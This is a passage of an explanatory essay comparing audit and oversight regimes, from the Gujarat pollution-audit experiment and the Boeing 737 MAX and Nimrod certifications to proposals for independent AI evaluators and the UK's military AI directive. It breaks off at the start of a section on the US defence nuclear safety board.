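The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

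But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Nobody involved trusted the audit system. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. The court rejected industry's request to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator didn't follow them up.

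### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, a lottery decided which auditor went to which plant, and the plant had to accept the result. The fee came from a central fund that the researchers had raised, so the plant could not withhold it. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave the auditor a modest profit.

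The researchers also arranged a backcheck, or second measurement, of a randomly chosen fifth of the readings. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they checked.

In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck, divided by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. They averaged these differences for water and for air, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. (The formula had a weakness, because an auditor who reported one pollutant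 too low could in principle compensate by reporting another too high.)

A simple inequality shows how these changes could work together. A false report pays when

F > qL

where F is the business that the false report wins, q is the chance that it costs the auditor its certificate, and L is the value of that certificate. Suppose a team has 15 clients paying 24,000 rupees each, and a lenient report secures one client's fee for next year. F is then 24,000 and L, counting one year's income, is 360,000. If q is 1 percent, the expected loss is only 3,600, so lying pays. If q is 20 percent, the expected loss is 72,000 and honesty pays.

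Backchecks make a false report more likely to be caught, and a higher fee means the auditor has more to lose if that happens. Assigning auditors by lottery and paying them from a central fund reduces what an auditor can gain from a false report, because the plant can no longer offer another contract as a reward. The plant could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to cover the auditor's larger expected loss.

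### False reports fell, and so did pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, the dust and soot in chimney gases, but backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Among the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of backcheck readings. Auditors who invented a reading apparently chose one that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because inventing a passing reading was cheaper than taking a real one.

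The pattern held across the other pollutants:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | About 67% |
| According to backchecks | 55.7% | About 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 28.8% | About 5.4% |

The reform therefore removed about four fifths of the false "compliant" readings, but auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

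Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms, and it counts against the view that auditors cannot help being biased. However, the estimated improvement is not statistically significant when the comparison also uses backchecks to allow for real differences in pollution.

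About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The drop came mainly from water pollutants, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules inflated the average effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings.

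The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. They cut their pollution but often remained above the limit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports probably would not have reduced pollution if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

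### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules received the whole package. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have produced meaningful estimates. The researchers also expected some parts to fail without the others. For example, auditors could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and backchecks would give auditors little incentive to be accurate if plants could still choose those known for leniency.

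There is limited evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began in the second year. Late in the experiment, researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old rules, and auditors who had recently been through one began to report more accurately at those plants. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that auditors respond to the risk of a second measurement.

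Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. An audit system that relies on the audited party to take part needs a penalty for failing to do so.

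### Enron, the PCAOB and the ritual of audit

Financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest with much larger sums at stake. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and overstated its profits until it collapsed in 2001. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so it risked losing consulting fees as well as audit fees if it challenged the accounts.

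Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private, nonprofit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and imposes fines. According to Kalkar and colleagues, compulsory fees on public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, oversees its budget.

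The PCAOB provides a check similar to Gujarat's backchecks, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market for third-party audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a study finding that one agency's internal surveillance team judged a class of complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The agency therefore had the expertise to produce better ratings but lacked a reason to let the more accurate team decide.

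Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, raised a broader objection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then produces whatever records auditors need, and an audit can certify that the paperwork is in order without showing whether the work is any good. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote Power's earlier description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

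The old Gujarat system fits this description well, since its reports satisfied the rules but gave the regulator very little information. The reform is the best reply to Power's objection. Auditors reported more violations and pollution fell, whereas merely improving the ritual would have made the reports look better without reducing pollution. But this reply depends on somebody being able to measure pollution without relying on the plant's records. A PCAOB inspector mostly reviews the auditor's files, so financial oversight remains more open to Power's criticism.

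AI audits face the same risk. The European Union's AI Act assigns some checks on high-risk systems to notified bodies, organisations that member states appoint to assess whether products meet the law. According to Verma and colleagues, much of these bodies' work is examining technical documents and risk procedures, though they also test systems. Developers often see such documents as optional and time-consuming, so an auditor who relies on them may start with a poor record of what happened.

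### AI audits in 2026

American states have begun to write rules for independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a body obtain official designation by demonstrating its expertise, independence and methods, but does not require developers to use a designated body. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

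Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which from 2028 requires developers of the largest AI models to undergo an annual independent audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues identify no authority that certifies or assigns them. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, "financially independent" could mean only that the auditor owns no shares in the developer, a standard that Gujarat's auditors could have met.

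Connecticut's pilot scheme may create a different problem. A company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. This should encourage companies to seek audits, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable, which raises F.

The largest developers have meanwhile made their own arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed evaluators, who are to have access similar to that of employees. In late September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That pledge is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that it was still unclear how to fund the evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits.

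Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose rules that would bar an evaluator from selling advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, for the same reason that Sarbanes-Oxley restricts what financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

The developers and evaluators have also argued over publication. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company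 staff watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information and does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. METR reviewed the Hugging Face attack on similar terms. Such terms are better than a veto, but the facts that show how dangerous a model is may be ones the developer considers confidential.

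Evaluators also need staff to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that one of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less even if their formal access stays the same.

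### A pooled fund for AI audits

In November, Kalkar and colleagues proposed an arrangement much closer to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or was unqualified, but could not pick a replacement. Another body would review samples of the evaluators' work, some chosen at random. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

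An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. If the evaluator and the company disagreed about access, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Plant, on agreed dates | Auditor reports to plant and regulator |
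| Gujarat, new rules | Lottery | Central fund | As before, plus unannounced backchecks | As before |
| California SB 813 | State approves evaluators; developer decides whether to use one | Probably developer | Developer | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably developer | Probably developer | Annual audit is compulsory; extent unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Unsettled | Developer | Evaluator, subject to cuts or sometimes approval |
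| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Fund administrator | Compulsory common fund | Evaluator requests; arbitrator settles disputes | Evaluator, with confidential details limited to certain readers |

Only the proposal takes all four powers away from the developer, and most of the bodies it needs do not exist yet. Illinois imposes the strongest audit requirement of the three arrangements that companies and states have adopted, but it may still let the developer choose its auditor, the practice that caused most of the damage in Gujarat.

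Copying Gujarat would also be harder than the proposal suggests. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough for a lottery to separate auditors from the plants they might have wanted to please. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. Many share the same professional circles and ideas about AI risk, so a lottery could remove the financial tie but leave the same blind spots.

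AI evaluations are also harder to backcheck than measurements of a chimney's emissions. A second emissions reading should be similar to the first, and it measures what the regulator cares about. But two teams that run the same test on an AI model may agree perfectly even if the test fails to predict how the model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. Paying evaluators when their results match those of a second test would reward careful work, but could also discourage them from trying a better method.

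### No duty on the armed forces

None of these laws appears to give an outsider the right to audit a military AI system. SB 813 doesn't compel anyone to undergo an audit, and SB 315 places its duty on companies that develop very large models. American states also have little power to regulate the federal armed forces. Two federal proposals would also make developers responsible for regular outside assessments of frontier models. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

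An Illinois audit could still cover a commercial model that the military also uses. But Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose and operating conditions the evaluator examined. A report on whether a developer manages catastrophic risks would provide little evidence that targeting software built on its model can recognise a school.

A defence ministry could adopt parts of the Gujarat reform without waiting for such a law. A body outside the ministry could assign testers to systems, pay them from its own budget and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. The teams would need security clearances, which would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. The outside body would also need a way to withdraw a system that failed, because the plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their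 electricity.

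## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX and the RAF Nimrod

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, a power like that of Gujarat's pollution regulator. That power is of little use if the regulator doesn't understand what it has approved. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, although several of the FAA's own specialists did not fully understand its new flight-control function. Two MAX aircraft crashed in the next two years, killing 346 people. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had no separate regulator when it lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006. Engineers had finished a long safety study of the Nimrod a year earlier.

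Both MAX crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had one such sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

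The fullest account of the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, which saved the aircraft. The captain logged the warnings but did not record that the crew had switched off the power.

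The next day's crew therefore lacked the most useful information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

### How Boeing's employees certified for the regulator

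The FAA has neither the staff nor the time to check every part of a new airliner, so it uses delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's employees make findings on the agency's behalf. Certification of the MAX began when Boeing applied for approval of a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, Boeing generally had to meet current standards only for what it had changed and whatever those changes affected.

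Boeing and the FAA then agreed which rules applied, and Boeing wrote plans for showing that each system met them. The FAA decided which plans its own engineers would judge and which it would hand to a unit inside Boeing, the Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's engineers did the tests and analyses. For delegated items, other Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, reviewed that work and decided on the FAA's behalf whether it complied. An FAA office supervised the unit, and the FAA issued the certificate on 8 March 2017.

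The representatives had the expertise and access to information that an overseer needs, but Boeing chose and paid them. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international technical review panel of aviation authorities, with members from the FAA and NASA, also found signs of "undue pressures" on these staff, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

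### Where the news about MCAS stopped

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It acted only when both the nose angle and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed as well, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and removed the g-force condition. One faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, and if a pilot corrected the movement, it could act again five seconds later.

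The US Transportation Department's inspector general and federal prosecutors later traced who had known of the change before the FAA certified the aircraft.

| Group | What it knew about the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing's flight-control engineers | Made the change in March 2016 |
| Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA on pilot training | Discovered it in a simulator in November 2016 |
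| FAA flight-test staff | Knew about it |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Said they were unfamiliar with it |
| FAA specialists who set pilot training | Not told |

Boeing never sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change, and the FAA's flight-test staff did not share what they knew with all the colleagues who needed it. The training specialists had agreed that pilots' manuals need not mention MCAS because they believed it operated only in rare conditions. Boeing's technical pilots took eight months to learn that this belief was wrong, which suggests that information was also shared poorly within the company.

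Boeing also had a reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had told airlines that pilots of older 737s would need only a short computer course to fly the MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted the more senior of the two in 2022.

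Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that some authorised representatives knew of the test and did not tell the FAA.

The FAA shares the blame. It at first kept the assessment of MCAS for its own engineers, then handed it to Boeing's unit. The international panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA had put "an inadequate number" of specialists on the new design (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019) and knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. An overseer that knows so little can't easily decide what to assess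 itself, since it has to identify the risky items from the manufacturer's descriptions.

More knowledge might not have been enough. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day. The FAA waited until 13 March. Regulators abroad had less technical information than the FAA, but they had not certified the aircraft themselves and had less to lose by admitting a mistake. (They had previously relied heavily on the FAA's approval, so they too had missed the problem until people died.)

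Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months showed that the regulatory system was flawed. It blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

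### The case for delegation

None of this shows that the FAA should do all certification work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Many of the new staff would have to come from manufacturers, which employ most of the people who understand modern aircraft. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the MAX's certification and recommended in 2020 that the FAA keep delegation and improve it.

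Delegation works best when it frees government specialists from routine work. If a Boeing employee checks the strength of a familiar bracket, the FAA's engineers have more time to review a new function that can move the tail without a command from the pilot. On the MAX, the FAA delegated the new function. Safe delegation therefore depends on whether a regulator can tell which items are new and dangerous before it delegates them, and whether it finds out when a delegated item changes.

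Congress tried to deal with both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must now review the assumptions behind it, including those about how pilots will react. The law also gives the FAA a say in choosing authorised representatives and bans managers from interfering with them.

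### The door plug, and which powers Boeing has regained

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and does not regulate airlines, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the panel at the factory to allow repairs to nearby rivets. Nobody recorded this, so nothing in the record prompted inspectors to check that the bolts had been put back.

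The accident resulted from a failure of production rather than design, and the 2020 law dealt mainly with design. But here too, the FAA had relied on the company's records. The safety board partly blamed the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement. Michael Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork and not enough on inspecting the work. When the FAA examined MAX production after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits.

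The FAA has since taken some powers from Boeing and partly returned them. A type certificate approves a design, but each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which Boeing's representatives used to issue. The FAA took over that job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After the door-plug failure, it limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated certification unit for three years and raised the limit to 42. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

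The FAA's inspectors and Boeing's representatives inspect aircraft from the same factory in alternating weeks, so comparing their findings could provide useful evidence. If the FAA's inspectors consistently found more defects, Boeing's representatives would probably be missing some. This check is weaker than the one in Gujarat because the two teams see different aircraft and factory staff know which team is coming.

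### The Nimrod's safety case

Britain's military relied more on written argument and less on regulation. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The armed forces followed only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so the Nimrod's safety case was among their first.

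Nimrod XV230 caught fire near Kandahar on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. A military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, according to The Independent. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to examine the wider causes. He concluded that the danger had been in the design for decades and that a competent safety case would have exposed it in time to prevent the loss.

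Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary of how the safety case was produced. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, listing the hazards and assessing how severe and likely each was. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, which dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a recently privatised defence research company, acted as independent adviser.

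BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open and more than 30 percent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed it without reading the reports properly, and the project team then closed the remaining hazards. One of them concerned the area where the fatal fire probably began, and the team judged it tolerable.

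The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of producing documents, so it had the same weakness as audits that certify paperwork.

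A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an accident has not happened in n similar years, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only yearly chances above roughly 3/n. Thirty years without an accident are therefore compatible with a chance of up to about 10 percent a year. The Nimrod's years were not similar, because in 1982 the RAF added air-to-air refuelling equipment, which created a new way for fuel to reach the hot pipe, so the years before then provide no evidence about that danger.

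The Nimrod case suggests that an outside reviewer is not enough. QinetiQ was outside the RAF, had the right expertise and could have read every report, but its customer was the project team that wanted the safety case finished. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* reports that the review named ten individuals at the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and accused the ministry of sacrificing safety to cut costs. No regulator had authority over all three organisations and the power to reject the safety case.

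### A regulator inside the ministry

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including one for an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer, the third most senior rank. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The review also called for shorter safety cases, written by the people responsible for the aircraft. That makes sense alongside a regulator, because those who fly and maintain an aircraft have to think about its dangers, and somebody else decides whether they have done it well enough.

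The authority writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft designs and approves the companies and units that design and maintain them. It can refuse, restrict or withdraw an approval. However, the service that will fly an aircraft issues the document that releases it for use. A service under operational pressure therefore makes the decision to fly, separately from the authority's certification of the design.

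In 2015 the ministry moved its aviation authority, other safety regulators and accident investigators into a new Defence Safety Authority. The defence secretary sets out the new body's powers in a charter, and the body publishes reports of its inquiries into serious accidents. The aviation authority had already shown that it could embarrass the ministry. Its inquiry into a 2012 collision between two RAF Tornado jets, which killed three airmen, listed the lack of a collision warning system as a contributing factor.

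The authority is therefore external to the RAF but not to the Ministry of Defence, which appoints its leaders, pays for it and supplies most of its staff. Many of the staff are serving officers who may return to the service they have been regulating. These ties matter more when the ministry itself wants to save money or get an aircraft into service quickly than when a contractor or squadron has been careless. Haddon-Cave had blamed the pressure to save money. Even so, an officer who wants to ignore a fire hazard now has to answer to someone whose career doesn't depend on keeping that aircraft flying.

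### Britain's rules for military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They cover object recognition, autonomous vehicles, planning aids and language models in personnel work, but leave out low-risk office tools. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for applying it did not yet exist.

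Many of the technical requirements are sound, and some would have helped in earlier cases. Teams must define the conditions in which a system works and test it at and beyond the limits of those conditions. They must keep training data separate from the data that a different team uses to verify the model. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. They must also monitor performance in use and take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. The directive forbids using AI at all where the difficulty of assuring a system creates too much risk.

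Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which decides who must approve it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that wants the system, such as the Army |

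The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a targeting aid misidentifies 10 percent of objects, and its developers expect a human check to catch nine in ten of those errors. The residual error rate is 1 percent. If hurried officers catch only two in ten, the true rate is 8 percent, but the approval is still based on the 1 percent figure. A team that overrates its safeguards can therefore get a lower rating and keep the decision within its own organisation. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds had a similar effect, because it made a dangerous function appear to need less protection.

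The directive also lets teams argue that AI is acceptable if it is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. The team that wants the system will usually make this comparison itself.

### Who checks that the forces comply

Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army, Navy and RAF, have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the organisations' first annual statements. The officers ensure that suitable processes exist but do not test or certify systems. Each organisation sends its statement to the ministry's second most senior civil servant and must support it with auditable evidence. The directive does not require anyone outside the ministry to audit that evidence.

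The summary reports that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", a judgement based on what the organisations wrote about themselves. It doesn't give the number of systems in use, their error rates or any example of a system that anybody refused or halted. It does, however, disclose that every statement reported a shortage of suitably qualified people, and the ministry describes its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage".

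The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel includes outside academics, industry experts and critics, and had met ten times by October 2025. It has reviewed draft policies and real cases, but it only gives advice. The directive recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky projects but does not require one. It says there "should" be such a mechanism, and uses "must" only for what is compulsory.

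JSP 936 names no separate regulator for AI. The 2025 summary mentions the Defence Safety Authority only as one of the 17 organisations with an officer responsible for their own use of AI. A regulator could still examine AI indirectly, because the directive requires teams to include its safety risks in the wider safety case for the system concerned. If the RAF put AI into an aircraft's flight controls, the Military Aviation Authority would presumably examine it as part of the aircraft. Errors by a program that recommends targets on a headquarters computer could kill more people than a Nimrod carried, but the program has no airworthiness certificate that a regulator could withhold.

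Extending the British model to such software would require more than a new office. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that objective criteria for accepting a safety argument about AI are hard to find, so two auditors may reach different verdicts. Auditors would also need to understand both safety engineering and data science. Suppliers may want to withhold the inner details of their argument to protect trade secrets, which could leave an auditor, like the FAA, with a description of a function instead of the function itself.

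*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a safety argument should cover a particular version of a system, for stated tasks and conditions, and say which changes require a fresh check. Under this rule, approval of an MCAS limited to 0.6 degrees would have lapsed when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The rule would matter even more for AI models, which developers update far more often than flight controls, but regulators would still need a way to learn of updates that the developer didn't report. The paper also warns that evidence pooled from several sources can be subject to common-cause failure.

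The ministry has not yet solved the easier problem of applying its own rules. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to manage evidence and how people work with AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the duty to monitor AI in use is not yet a concrete contract term. Without one, a supplier could refuse to hand over the data needed for monitoring.

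The directive provides for a review at least every two years, so the first is due by November 2026. A modest change would let the Defence Safety Authority choose some AI systems at random, including ones rated moderate or minor, recalculate their ratings from the original evidence and suspend any that fail. The authority would still belong to the ministry, and it would need AI specialists, whom the forces are already struggling to recruit.

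## Defence nuclear safety: an outside board and a self-regulating navy

Britain's Defence Safety Authority belongs to the ministry it regulates. The United States went further in 1988, when Congress created a civilian board outside the Department of Energy (DOE) to review safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. The US Navy's reactor programme has no such board and largely regulates itself, yet it has a strong safety record. It is probably the best counterexample to the claim that outside oversight is always better.

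### A board that can recommend but not order

During the Cold War, the government shielded the nuclear weapons plants from independent oversight so that they could produce as much as possible. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). By the late 1980s, revelations about reckless operations and pressure from workers and residents had persuaded Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board would give independent analysis and advice to the Secretary of Energy, who both operated and regulated the sites, and still does, according to DOE official Greg Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

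The law calls for a board of five civilian experts in nuclear safety, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same political party. The board has about 130 employees, according to the campaign group SRS Watch. Its technical staff hold security clearances, and some work full time at the weapons sites as resident inspectors.

Workers can also take safety concerns directly to the Board. It investigated one set of allegations from Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear warheads. The allegations concerned quality checks on parts that keep a nuclear explosive safe during that work. In October 2025 the Board sent DOE a list of 19 possible improvements.

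The Board cannot order DOE to make changes. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must answer but may reject. In 2019 it issued one about the facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board worried that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to significant doses of radiation. DOE rejected the recommendation.

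In October 2023 the Board used another of its powers and required DOE to provide a report and briefing every year on upgrades to the facilities' safety systems. The request suggests that DOE was making some improvements despite the rejection, so the Board may have had more influence than the formal outcome shows. But DOE did not deliver the report due in April 2026, and the Board was still waiting for it in July.

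DOE can also leave a problem unresolved for years. In 2012 the Board recommended decontaminating another Savannah River building, where a fire could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation. Six years later, DOE had still not resolved the problem to the Board's satisfaction, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018).

### Who decides what the Board may see

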